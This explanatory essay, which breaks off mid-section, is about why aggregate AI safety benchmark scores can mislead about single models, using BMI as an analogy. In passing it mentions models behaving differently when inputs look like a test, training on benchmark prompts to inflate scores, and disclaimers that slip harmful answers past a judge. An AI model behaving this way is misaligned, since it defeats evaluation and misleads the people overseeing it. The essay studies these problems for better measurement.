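# When aggregate benchmark scores mislead about individual model behavior

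## What an aggregate score says, and three ways to misread it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts and a method for scoring a model's responses. Developers and auditors usually report the result as a single number, such as 86% of questions answered correctly or 95% of harmful requests handled safely. This number is an aggregate score, an average of the model's results over many prompts. An accurate average can still give the wrong idea of one model, one product that runs on it, or one kind of request. Body mass index, a population statistic that doctors use to judge individual patients, can mislead in the same way.

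People use these scores to make decisions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) notes that developers cite benchmark results in system cards, the technical disclosures that accompany new models, and that auditors rely on these results when they recommend for or against a release. The European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) raises concerns about this use, because the classification means little if the benchmark fails to capture the risk.

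### Items, judges and the thing behind them

The smallest unit of a benchmark is the item, a single test prompt together with its scoring rule. In mathematics the rule can be simple. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, an answer is correct if it exactly matches the stored one. Safety has no such answer key, so a grader has to decide, for example, whether a reply to a request for help with a scam counts as unsafe. With thousands of replies to grade, the grader is usually another language model working from written instructions, an arrangement called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model).

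The judge's instructions vary between benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compare five safety benchmarks, all of which take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. The judge in HarmEval flags any response that raises an ethical concern. In JailbreakBench, a response counts as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details, while in ForbiddenQuestions any level of answer is enough. HEx-PHI scores responses from 1 to 5, so it also needs a cutoff for unsafe responses (Khan and Hadfield-Menell use 4). StrongREJECT combines non-refusal, specificity and convincingness into a score between 0 and 1. A vague, half-useful reply to the scam request would probably count as unsafe under the ForbiddenQuestions rule but probably not under the JailbreakBench rule. An "unsafe rate" therefore depends on both the model and the scoring rule.

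People use benchmark items mainly to learn about an underlying attribute, such as mathematical reasoning or the tendency to refuse harmful requests, which measurement theorists call the construct. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines a construct as an abstract concept that nobody can measure directly. Evaluators therefore use a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure, in its place. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, where the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the proxy is the share of word problems for which the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.

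Safety tests often rely on a series of proxies. A judge model's verdict stands in for refusal, refusal for safe behavior, and safe behavior for less harm in the world. Each of these connections can be weak. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm. Evaluators who have decided to grade by machine will also lean towards whatever a machine can grade. The International Network advises evaluators to make the decision to automate grading an explicit step in the design and to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

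### Where the weights come from

Once every item has a result, the evaluator averages. It helps to sort the items into subgroups first, for example harm categories. If $r_g$ is the share of safe responses in subgroup $g$, and $w_g$ is the weight of that subgroup, the aggregate score is

$$A = \sum_g w_g \, r_g, \qquad \text{with } \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

Every average has weights, even if nobody chose them. An evaluator who divides the number of safe responses by the number of items gives each category a weight equal to its share of the items. Common testing software does this by default. According to *Groups & Benchmarks*, a manual page for the open-source testing program lm-evaluation-harness, a subject with 200 questions contributes more to the overall score than a subject with 50 (four times as much) unless the user asks for equal weights. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security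 Institute, has the same default. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes an overall metric computed over all samples, with the mean of the category values as an option.

So the weights are often accidental. A category has many items because examples of it were easy to find. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) describes ten earlier safety datasets with many items on fraud and sexual content and very few on self-harm. *SORRY-Bench* itself uses 10 prompts for each of 44 categories, 440 in all. This weighting is deliberate, but it still reflects a judgment that animal-related crime should affect the score as much as self-harm does.

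Equal weights also make the overall score more sensitive to lucky answers in small groups. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, has 484 items for character recognition and as few as 10 for some other abilities. In an average over items, every solved item counts the same. In an equal-weighted average over the benchmark's 21 abilities, one more solved item raises the overall score by about half a percentage point if it is in a ten-item group, but only about a hundredth of a percentage point if it is in character recognition.

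A third option is to weight each category by how often it comes up in real use. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by that category's share of real queries, because those shares differ by orders of magnitude. Their product is one term of the sum above, for failures instead of safe responses and with traffic in place of item counts. It still treats every failure as equally bad. Someone who thinks that a failure on weapons matters more than a failure on defamation needs weights for severity as well, and will get yet another number from the same responses. I doubt that

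 any single set of weights could serve every purpose.

### Two models with the same score

A safety benchmark might have 1,000 prompts, 100 of which concern self-harm. If two models each respond safely to 950 prompts, both score 95%. Model A fails 5% of the time in every category, so it fails on 5 self-harm prompts and 45 others. Model B fails on 50 of the 100 self-harm prompts and no others.

Now suppose both models run in services where self-harm makes up different shares of the traffic, and their failure rates within each category stay the same.

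| Self-harm share of traffic | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10% (as in the benchmark) | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 5% | 20% |

Model B's overall failure rate is always half the self-harm share. On a support line where 40% of messages concern self-harm, it fails four times as often as Model A. In an office assistant where the share is 1%, it fails a tenth as often, and an operator who cares only about the total would be right to prefer it. (This is not Simpson's paradox, in which one model does better in every subgroup and still loses overall. Here each model wins somewhere.)

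The algebra shows why Model A never moves. If the traffic has weights $v_g$ where the benchmark had $w_g$, the score changes by

$$\sum_g (v_g - w_g)\, r_g,$$

which is zero whenever $r_g$ is the same in every subgroup. The choice of weights matters only to the extent that a model is uneven, and the aggregate score gives no clue to how uneven it is.

An aggregate score does limit how often a model can fail within a subgroup. If a model fails on a share $F$ of all items, its failure rate in a subgroup of weight $w_g$ cannot exceed $F / w_g$. With 5% failures overall, the failure rate in a category that holds 10% of the items can be as high as 50%, which is Model B's rate. In a category that holds 5% of the items or fewer, the model could fail on every item.

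### What the average does answer

None of this makes the 95% false. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of test items, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The estimate may be much the same for both, but the uncertainty differs because only generalized accuracy depends on which items happened to be chosen for the test. If the 1,000 prompts in the example are a random sample from a larger pool, the usual 95% margin on generalized accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points either way. Sampling more prompts would shrink that margin but would not make the pool more like anyone's actual traffic.

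An aggregate score is also a reasonable way to compare models, or successive versions of one model, as long as the items, scoring rule and weights stay fixed. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) recommends reading a score as performance on a specific mixture of items, but still considers aggregates vital for tracking progress. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, also acknowledges that a composite score can rank models by overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. For some decisions, an average is the right quantity. An operator who wants to know how many unsafe responses to expect per million requests needs the average failure rate, weighted by their own traffic. On the support line above, the expected number is 50,000 for Model A and 200,000 for Model B.

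How well a score supports a claim also depends largely on how far the claim goes beyond the test items. Salaudeen and colleagues consider a system that accurately solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This is decent evidence that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. A benchmark that can't support the broader claim may still be worth keeping because it supports the narrower one.

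### Three misreadings

Three inferences go further than the average allows, and they are worth keeping apart because each can fail when the other two are sound.

The simplest misreading is to assume that the overall score holds for one subgroup. A reader sees 95% and assumes that a user who asks about self-harm will get a safe response about 95% of the time. With Model B the figure is 50%. This mistake can happen even when the test matches real traffic. If self-harm makes up exactly 10% of a service's requests, the overall figure of 95% is correct, but it is still far too high for that 10%. Some benchmark designers guard against this mistake by also publishing category scores. *AILuminate* (2025), which presents a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, describes a grade for each of 12 hazard categories alongside the overall one, because different deployments may have different hazard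 profiles.

A deployment, meaning a model as used in one setting, with its own system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), safeguards, access route and mix of inputs, brings in the inference from the test to one deployment. It can go wrong in two ways. The mix may differ, as on the support line. Or the model may behave differently on the same kind of request, because the operator has changed its instructions or removed a filter. Write $s_g$ for the rate of safe responses in the deployment, and the gap between the deployment and the benchmark splits into two parts:

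$$\sum_g v_g s_g - \sum_g w_g r_g = \sum_g (v_g - w_g)\, r_g + \sum_g v_g\,(s_g - r_g).$$

An operator with good traffic records can calculate the first part on the right from published category scores, but needs new tests under the conditions of use to measure the second. For example, version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark covers only single exchanges of one prompt and one response, so reweighting its results can't give a failure rate for long conversations. The International Network also raises the possibility that a model may behave differently when cues in the input suggest a test, and real users are unlikely to supply such cues.

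The remaining inference is from a pattern across many models to the behavior of one. Suppose that across fifty models, higher benchmark scores go with fewer harmful incidents after release, with a correlation of 0.8. That would be a strong result, and useful for setting policy for the whole industry. But if we used a linear fit to predict each model's incident rate from its score, the standard deviation of the errors would still be 60% of the standard deviation of the incident rates themselves. Any one model's incident rate could be well above or below the prediction.

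A model could also sit off the line for a reason that the other models do not share. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site, and whose top scorers are the models that had the site in their training data. The scores are stable and reproducible, but they reflect memory instead of coding ability. If only one model in fifty had seen the site, the benchmark would rank the other forty-nine sensibly and its overall correlation with coding ability might barely suffer, but its score for the fiftieth would be worthless. To apply a pattern found across models to a single model, one needs reason to think that the items work the same way for that model as for the rest. Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance.

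## What body mass index shows about judging individuals by a population measure

Doctors have long used body mass index, or BMI, to draw conclusions about one patient from a pattern across many people. This inference is easier to check than a similar one about an AI model, because a scanner can measure a person's fat directly. Researchers have therefore counted how often BMI misclassifies people and identified who those people are.

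### From the average man to the patient

The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet was looking for the proportions of an average man when he published the body mass index formula in 1832. He found that weight scaled best with the square of height among French and Scottish men, according to the commentary *Fat but fit…and cold?* According to *The History and Faults of the Body Mass Index*, the insurer Metropolitan Life took up the idea of a normal weight because it noticed a growing number of claims from obese policyholders, and its statistician Louis Dublin drew up tables of normal weights for clients in the 1950s.

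The physiologist Ancel Keys and colleagues gave the body mass index (BMI) its modern name in their 1972 paper *Indices of relative weight and obesity*. They compared several ways of combining height and weight in 7,424 healthy men from five countries. They wanted an index that correlated as little as possible with height and as much as possible with measured fatness. Weight divided by height squared did slightly better than weight divided by height. They also liked its simplicity and its "applicability to all populations at all times", although their sample included no women. According to the review *Unpacking adiposity*, they explicitly judged BMI appropriate for population studies but inappropriate for assessing individuals.

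It went into clinics anyway. The US National Institutes of Health adopted BMI as a way to identify obesity in 1985, and a World Health Organization (WHO) committee proposed cut-offs in 1993. The formula is

$$\text{BMI} = \frac{\text{weight in kilograms}}{(\text{height in meters})^2}.$$

A BMI below 18.5 now counts as underweight, 18.5 to 24.9 as normal, 25 to 29.9 as overweight, and 30 or more as obese. Someone 1.75 meters tall reaches the obesity cut-off at about 92 kilograms. Caleyachetty, Barber and colleagues explain in *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk* (2021) that this cut-off came from studies of how BMI relates to mortality in exclusively White populations in Europe and the United States. The cut-offs turned a correlation across a population into a yes-or-no classification of each patient.

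### Healthy at a high BMI, unhealthy at a normal one

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission once proposed rules that would let employers penalize workers by up to 30% of health insurance costs for missing health criteria such as a target BMI. *Misclassification of cardiometabolic health when using body mass index categories in NHANES* (Tomiyama et al., 2016) examined how well BMI would work as such a criterion, using data on 40,420 adults from the 2005–2012 rounds of NHANES, a nationally representative US survey that includes physical examinations and blood tests. The study classified people as metabolically healthy or unhealthy based on their blood pressure, triglycerides, cholesterol, glucose, insulin resistance and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), and compared this with their BMI class.

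Nearly half of the overweight people were metabolically healthy, as were 29% of the obese people and 16% of those in the heavier obesity classes. The review *Medical Nutrition Education for Health, Not Harm* applies the 29% figure only to the mildest class of obesity. Over 30% of people with a normal BMI were metabolically unhealthy. At these rates, BMI would misclassify the metabolic health of about 75 million adults nationwide.

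The healthy share falls as BMI rises, from a little under 70% at normal weight to about half, then to 29%, then to 16%. BMI therefore ranks these groups correctly by average health, but an employer who fines individual workers needs a measure that is accurate for each worker. Out of every 100 obese workers, the employer would fine 29 with healthy markers, and out of every 100 workers of normal weight, more than 30 with poor markers would not be fined.

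"Misclassification" may be too strong a word for some of these cases, because the blood markers are a proxy too. Rubino, Cummings and colleagues (2025), in *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity*, the report of a *Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* commission, point out that excess fat can cause illness in the joints or lungs of someone with normal metabolic function. Some of the 29% may have been ill in ways the study did not look for.

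A company that buys any AI model scoring above 95% on a safety benchmark is in the employer's position. This rule may well raise the average safety of the models the company buys. But the company will also reject some models that would have been safe in its own service and accept some that would not. The number of these mistakes depends on how closely the score tracks safety in that service, which the company can't learn from the scores.

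### Totals that match and people who do not

In *The WHO BMI System Misclassifies Weight Status in Adults*, Milanese, Itani and colleagues (2025) measured the body fat of 1,351 adults in northern Italy using dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), a scan that distinguishes fat from lean tissue. They classified each person twice, once by BMI and once by body-fat percentage, with separate body-fat cut-offs by sex and age.

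| Class | People, by BMI | People, by body fat | In the BMI class and confirmed by body fat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | 19 | 84 | 6 (32%) |
| Normal weight | 787 | 773 | 615 (78%) |
| Overweight | 354 | 316 | 165 (47%) |
| Obesity | 191 | 178 | 126 (66%) |

Apart from the underweight class, the totals in the two middle columns are close. The obesity rate in this group is 14.1% by BMI and 13.2% by the scans, which is close enough for most public health planning. Yet BMI put 439 of the 1,351 people, or 32.5%, in the wrong class. The totals are close because the errors nearly cancel. Of the 787 people with a normal BMI, 172 belonged in another class according to their body fat, and 158 people from other BMI classes belonged in the normal one.

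Most of these errors were small. The two methods differed by one class in 427 of the 439 cases, and many of those people were presumably close to a cutoff. The other 12 people were two classes off, including 4 whose BMI indicated obesity but whose body fat was normal.

The last column of the table shows how far to trust a BMI class once a person is in it. To see how many people BMI misses, a doctor needs to start from the scans. Of the 178 people with excess fat, BMI identified 126, or 71%. Of the 84 with too little fat, it identified 6, or 7%, and put 76 of the rest in the normal class. Milanese and colleagues conclude that BMI inflates the prevalence of underweight, and HealthDay repeated this, but the study's counts show the opposite, with 19 people underweight by BMI and 84 with too little fat by scan.

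The one-third error rate may not hold for Italy as a whole. The volunteers came from university mailing lists and online advertisements in one region, and the study excluded people who had certain illnesses or took drugs that affect weight. Even so, errors could cancel out in any sample as a matter of arithmetic.

The same problem could arise with the judge models that grade safety benchmarks. Suppose human graders find 132 unsafe responses among 1,000, and the judge catches 93 of them but also flags 48 harmless responses, for a total of 141. The judge has missed 39 unsafe responses, but its overall unsafe rate is within a percentage point of the human graders' rate because the two kinds of error mostly cancel. Those errors would matter a great deal to an operator who used the same judge to block individual replies, and they might not cancel on a different set of prompts.

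### The same BMI in different bodies

The women in the Italian study had a lower average BMI than the men (24.5 against 25.8) but much more body fat (31.2% against 22.5%). The body-fat cut-offs account for this sex difference. At 30% body fat, a 25-year-old man counts as obese and a 25-year-old woman as normal. The BMI cut-offs are the same for both sexes.

Age matters because people tend to lose muscle and gain fat as they get older, sometimes with little change in weight. Based on the study's counts, BMI misclassified 29% of people under 40, 30% of those aged 40 to 59, 37% of those aged 60 to 79, and 49% of those aged 80 or over (22 of 45). The article's text gives 42% for the youngest group and 5% for the oldest, but these are each group's share of all the errors. The oldest group's share is small because the study included few people that old.

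An overall error rate can hide this kind of variation. Men and women had almost identical rates, 32.7% and 32.3%. But among overweight people aged 40 to 59, BMI was wrong for 13 of 21 men and 10 of 35 women. These groups are too small to give a reliable estimate of the gap, but the similar overall rates did not guarantee that BMI worked equally well for both sexes at every age.

Two people with the same amount of fat can also carry it in different places. Scientific American's *Now There Are Better Ways Than BMI Charts to Assess Health Risks* describes a 2018 study of MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large medical database. People with fat concentrated in the abdomen had a higher risk of type 2 diabetes and heart disease than people of the same age and BMI whose fat was more spread out. Similarly, Models A and B had equal scores but failed in different places.

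For ethnicity, Caleyachetty and colleagues followed 1,472,819 adults in England through their medical records for a median of 6.5 years, during which 97,823 developed type 2 diabetes. They estimated how the rate of new diabetes rises with BMI in each ethnic group, after adjusting for age and sex. Then they took the rate for White people at a BMI of 30 and looked for the BMI at which each other group reached the same rate. In symbols, if $I_g(b)$ is the rate in group $g$ at BMI $b$, they solved

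$$I_g(b_g) = I_{\text{White}}(30)$$

for the equivalent cut-off $b_g$. It was 28.1 for Black people, 26.9 for Chinese people, 26.6 for Arab people and 23.9 for South Asian people. The average BMI of the South Asian participants was 25.1, so the average South Asian participant was already past the point where the diabetes risk matched that of a White person on the line for obesity.

These cut-offs are specific to diabetes. In 2004, a WHO consultation recalculated cut-offs from body-fat percentages in several Asian countries, and its figure for South Asian and Chinese populations was 27.5. A third outcome, such as heart disease, might give another number. This may also partly explain why Tomiyama and colleagues found no significant interaction between race and BMI in their US data. They looked at current blood markers instead of future diabetes, and studied a different mix of ethnic groups.

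BMI therefore lacks measurement invariance: people with the same risk get different scores depending on their group. If a safety benchmark has the same fault, a score of 95% could mean different things for an English-language service and a Thai one, or for two families of models. Separate cut-offs would help only if someone had outcome data for each group, and Caleyachetty and colleagues needed the records of 75,956 South Asian patients to set a cut-off for that group.

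### Is it good enough for populations?

Defenders of BMI often accept that it can misjudge individuals but argue that it is still fine for research and public health because individual errors average out across a population. In the National Academies' *Obesity*, Cynthia Ogden, an epidemiologist who manages the NHANES analysis group, says that BMI correlates strongly with body fat at the population level and is useful for following trends. She also notes that the association with fat varies by ethnic group.

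Visokay and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *How to measure obesity in public health research?*, tested the defense with NHANES data from 2011 to 2023. They compared obesity across demographic groups using BMI, waist circumference and DXA scans. Whether men or women had more obesity depended on the measure. Some differences between racial groups also changed in size or direction.

Suppose, for example, that scans of 100 men and 100 women find 35 obese men and 25 obese women. BMI misses 13 of the obese men and wrongly flags 6 other men, so it counts 28 obese men. It misses 4 of the obese women and wrongly flags 11 other women, so it counts 32 obese women. Both methods find 60 obese people out of 200, but BMI makes obesity look more common among the women when the scans show it is more common among the men.

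More generally, if the true prevalence in group $g$ is $p_g$, the proxy misses a share $m_g$ of the true cases and wrongly flags a share $f_g$ of everyone else, then

$$\text{measured prevalence} - \text{true prevalence} = (1 - p_g)\,f_g - p_g\,m_g.$$

The estimated difference between two groups is correct only if this error is the same in both. A larger sample does not remove the error, because it does not change $m_g$ or $f_g$. Estimated trends over time can still be correct if the error is stable from year to year, so Ogden's claim about trends is better supported than a claim about which group has more obesity.

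A DXA scan measures fat percentage, but someone still has to decide how much fat counts as obesity. Visokay's slides, *BMI may predict adiposity, but not well enough for valid population inference*, use cutoffs of 42% for women and 30% for men. Milanese and colleagues used 39% to 41% for women and 26% to 31% for men, depending on age. Lowering the cutoff for women would raise their measured obesity rate and could shrink or reverse the gap between the sexes. The result for sex therefore shows that BMI disagrees with one reasonable definition of obesity, though it might agree better with others.

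Official statistics can go wrong in a similar way. The Health Survey for England 2022 did not use the lower BMI thresholds that UK guidance now recommends for some ethnic groups. Sheffield Hallam University's *Beyond BMI* warns that the survey may have undercounted obesity in those groups and so understated the health gap between them and everyone else.

Visokay and colleagues also propose a correction. Researchers scan a subset of people, estimate how BMI-based obesity differs from scan-based obesity, and use that estimate to adjust the results for everyone who has only a BMI. In their validation, the corrected associations were close to those from scans.

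A leaderboard of AI models also compares groups, with each model's responses forming one group. If one model surrounds its harmful answers with disclaimers and the judge therefore misses more of them, that model could rank above a safer competitor. The average unsafe rate across both models could still be correct. The equivalent fix is for people to grade a random sample of responses from each model, because a sample pooled across models would hide the difference in how often the judge misses each model's harmful answers.

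### The case for keeping BMI

BMI needs only a scale and a tape measure. In *Use of BMI alone is an imperfect clinical measure*, an article for the American Medical Association (AMA), Berg grants that BMI is cheap, has standard cut-offs, and correlates strongly with body fat as measured by the most accurate methods. Adab, Pallan and Whincup write in *Is BMI the best measure of obesity?* that it "works for most people most of the time".

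In a US study of 2,225 adults with both scans and body measurements (Medicine Today, *How accurate is BMI as a measure of obesity?*, 2025), about 98% of those who were obese by BMI had excess fat (JAMA Network, *Prevalence of obesity with and without confirmation of excess adiposity*).

Much of the gap between that result and the Italian figure of 66% may come from the studies' different cutoffs for body fat. Among the 191 Italians who were obese by BMI, 126 had enough fat to count as obese and another 61 had enough to count as overweight, for a total of 187, or 98%. BMI was very good at identifying people with more fat than normal, but much less good at measuring how much extra fat they had.

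Estimates of how often a normal BMI hides obesity vary even more. Scientific American cites a study of about 3,000 Israelis in which roughly a third of people with a normal BMI were obese by body fat. In the Italian sample, the figure was 6 out of 787. Yftach Gepner, who worked on the Israeli study, compared using BMI to determine obesity to flipping a coin. An error rate of a third in two of the classes is bad but still better than a coin's, and the Italian results are much better than that.

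BMI is most informative at the top of its range. HealthDay's *High prevalence of clinical obesity seen even with normal BMI* (2026) describes a study of 5,642 US adults that looked for clinical obesity, defined as excess fat together with impaired organs or physical function. According to ACDIS's *New obesity criteria would capture over a quarter of U.S. adults*, the study found it in 26.1% of people with a normal BMI and 85.3% of those in the highest obesity class. The rate in the overweight class was 50.3%, so a BMI in that range is, on its own, almost no help in telling whether a given person is affected.

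The same may be true of safety scores. If a model gives unsafe answers to half of a well-made set of harmful requests, its developer probably doesn't need a second test before holding back its release. A very good score is weaker evidence of safety, much as a normal BMI did not guarantee good health in either of the US studies.

### Screening with BMI, diagnosing with something else

In a policy adopted in 2023, the American Medical Association accepts that BMI correlates with fat mass in the general population but says that it "loses predictability when applied on the individual level". It suggests using BMI together with other measures, such as waist circumference or body composition, and opposes using it as the sole criterion for denying insurance reimbursement. This limits the harm a patient can suffer from a misleading BMI, but leaves open how a doctor should combine the measures.

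Rubino and colleagues set out a procedure. Their commission of 58 experts recommends BMI only for population research and for screening, and separates the diagnosis of an individual into steps:

1. BMI identifies people who may have excess fat.
2. A direct measurement of body fat, or at least one further body measurement such as waist circumference, confirms it. Above a BMI of 40, doctors can assume excess fat and skip this step.
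3. The doctor then looks for reduced organ function, or substantial limits on daily activities, due to the excess fat. Patients with either have clinical obesity, which calls for treatment. Patients with neither have preclinical obesity, which usually calls for counseling and monitoring.

Each measure is now used for a purpose it suits. BMI is cheap enough to use for everyone, and fewer people receive the more expensive examinations. The last step also changes what is diagnosed, from the amount of fat to the harm it has done.

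The procedure is based on expert consensus, and the commissioners did not formally review evidence on treatment outcomes. *Preclinical and clinical obesity*, which tested the criteria in three studies, notes that high BMI closely tracks body fatness in the general population. If the second step confirms 98% of people who screen positive, it changes the result for very few.

The people who pass the screen are a bigger problem. Researchers could identify the 26.1% of adults with a normal BMI who met the criteria for clinical obesity because the study had measured everyone. A clinic that uses a tape measure only when BMI is high would miss them, and it can't learn how many it misses unless it also examines some of the people it clears. The 26.1% may be too high, since survey data can rarely show that a problem such as high blood pressure is due to fat.

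An AI developer could adopt the same design, with a broad benchmark as the screen and expert testing of the low-scoring categories as the follow-up. The developer would also need to have experts test some high-scoring categories, preferably chosen at random. Otherwise the experts would never examine a category that scores well because its prompts are too easy.

### Where the comparison with models breaks down

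BMI is a ratio of two body measurements, while a benchmark score is an average over many items. The evidence on BMI is therefore most useful for understanding proxies and how well data on many individuals can support conclusions about one. It is less useful for understanding the gap between a model's overall score and its score on self-harm items, because a person's BMI can't be broken down into category scores.

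Evaluators also have no instrument that measures a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests the way DXA scans measure body fat. Milanese and colleagues could count BMI's errors because DXA gave them a more accurate measurement for each person. People can grade individual responses, which lets evaluators measure a judge model's errors, but this doesn't show how the tested model behaves on other prompts. Caleyachetty and colleagues used a later outcome, diabetes, instead of a scanner. The counterpart for models would be harm or failures outside the benchmark, which are harder to record than a diagnosis.

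Then there is the matter of independence. The participants in a health survey are mostly unrelated, but many AI models are close relatives. Some are successive versions of one model, and others share training data or learned from another model's outputs. A correlation across fifty models may therefore rest on much less evidence than the number suggests. A standard approximation for the effective sample size, when $n$ models fall into families of size $m$ and results within a family correlate at $\rho$, is

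$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With fifty models in ten families of five and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to about twelve.

An error about a model also does more harm because the model is copied. A wrong verdict affects everyone who uses the model, whereas a doctor who misjudges one patient's BMI harms only that patient. But copies also make models far easier to examine. An evaluator can give a model 10,000 self-harm prompts, change the system prompt, and start again from the same state, which no doctor can do with a patient. Because evaluators can gather so much direct evidence, they have less excuse for judging a model by the pattern across other models.

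Finally, developers can train a model on a benchmark's test prompts or close imitations of them, deliberately or by accident, and raise the score with little change in how the model treats other requests. Patients can also lower their BMI without getting healthier, for example by losing muscle. But a ten-year-old study of BMI and body fat is still informative because human physiology changes slowly, while a validation study of last year's models may no longer apply because the relation between a benchmark score and safe behavior can change with the next release.

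## When pooling results can reverse a comparison, and when it cannot

BMI can make obesity look more common among women even when body scans show it is more common among men, because BMI's errors differ by sex. A comparison can also come out backwards when every measurement is right, if the two sides face different mixes of easy and hard cases. In the extreme form, known as Simpson's paradox, one side does better in every subgroup but worse overall.

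Suppose models A and B give safe responses at rates $a_g$ and $b_g$ in subgroup $g$, which makes up a share $w^A_g$ of the prompts A answers and $w^B_g$ of those B answers. A reversal in B's favor means that

$$a_g > b_g \ \text{ for every } g, \qquad \text{and yet} \qquad \sum_g w^A_g\, a_g < \sum_g w^B_g\, b_g.$$

Some definitions, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), also include cases where the overall gap merely disappears. It disappears in the example that the statistician Edward Simpson published in 1951. Treated men recovered more often than untreated men (61% against 57%), and so did treated women (44% against 40%), but the recovery rate for all patients was 50% with or without treatment.

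### Berkeley, 1973

The best-known example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 the university admitted 44% of its 8,442 male applicants but 35% of its 4,321 female applicants, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell then examined the decisions department by department. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) gives the counts for six departments.

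| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants. They drew 51% of the male applicants but only 7% of the female applicants. Most of the women applied to departments with low admission rates.

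These figures don't strictly meet the definition, because men did slightly better in departments C and E. Early Covid-19 data provide a real case that meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a larger share of people with known cases died in Italy than in China overall, but within every age group a larger share died in China.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* removes the effect of where people applied by weighting each department's admission rates for both sexes by its share of all applicants. The overall admission rate is then 39% for men and 43% for women. The size of that gap depends heavily on the weights. If both sexes had applied to departments in the proportions that men did, women would lead by 7 points (52% to 45%). If both had applied in the proportions that women did, the rates would be almost equal, at 30.4% for women and 30.2% for men.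 Most of the women's advantage comes from department A, where few women applied.

### Equal weights rule out a reversal

Now suppose that both models answer the same items, so that $w^A_g = w^B_g = w_g$. The difference between their overall scores is

$$\sum_g w_g\, a_g - \sum_g w_g\, b_g = \sum_g w_g\,(a_g - b_g).$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so at least one is positive. If A wins every subgroup, then every $a_g - b_g$ is positive, so their weighted sum is positive and A must win overall. This holds even if the weights are unreasonable, such as 90% on defamation, as long as both models have the same weights.

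A standard benchmark meets this condition, so Simpson's paradox cannot reverse the order of two models if the score is a plain average and every response counts.

The proof applies only when one model wins in every group. If each model wins in at least one group, the overall winner depends on how the groups are weighted, even when both models' scores use the same weights. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) reports that 7 of 15 pairs of models change order between languages. In one pair, GPT-4o leads GPT-5.4 by 35.6 points in English and trails it by 11.3 in Spanish. With only these two languages, GPT-4o would win overall if English had more than 24% of the weight.

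Some rankings change little from one subgroup to another. *CompanionBench* (2026) tested 28 AI companionship systems on the same set of user personas and ranked them separately within 24 subgroups in two languages. These rankings correlated with the overall ranking at between 0.82 and nearly 1, with a median of 0.95. Some subgroups were harder than others, but the added difficulty mostly affected every system.

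### What unequal weights can do

In this example, one model outperforms the other on both ordinary and adversarial prompts (attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers), but the two models receive different mixes. Model A's prompts are 20% ordinary and 80% adversarial, while Model B's are 90% ordinary and 10% adversarial.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Pooled, own traffic | Pooled, 50/50 |
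|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 80% | 83.8% | 89.5% |
| Model B | 98% | 70% | 95.2% | 84.0% |

Model A is safer than Model B on both kinds of prompt, but its overall score is 11.4 points lower because it received a larger share of adversarial prompts. With B's mix of prompts, A would score 97.1%, which is 13.3 points higher than its actual score and 1.9 points higher than B's.

The mixes don't need to be this far apart for the comparison to reverse. If 10% of B's traffic is adversarial, the models tie when A's adversarial share is 20%, and B leads whenever A's share is higher. But if more than about 64% of B's traffic is adversarial, B's pooled rate falls below 80%, A's lowest subgroup rate. A then wins whatever its own mix, because a pooled rate always lies between the lowest and highest subgroup rates. For the same reason, no difference in traffic can reverse a comparison in which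 one model's worst subgroup rate is higher than the other's best.

Equal weights also keep the pooled difference within the range of the subgroup differences. With a 50/50 mix, the pooled difference is 5.5 points, between the 1 point on ordinary prompts and the 10 on adversarial ones. A pooled odds ratio, a measure common in medical statistics, can fall outside the range of the subgroup ratios. A's odds of a safe response are 2.02 times B's on ordinary prompts and 1.71 times B's on adversarial ones, but only 1.62 times B's on the 50/50 mix. The pooled ratio still favors A, but by less than the ratio for either kind of prompt.

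The Stanford Encyclopedia cites simulations in which a full reversal occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. This low rate is not reassuring for deployment data, because nobody assigns traffic to AI products at random. An operator who sends the most dangerous requests to the most trusted model creates the kind of imbalance that a reversal requires.

### Where models face different mixes

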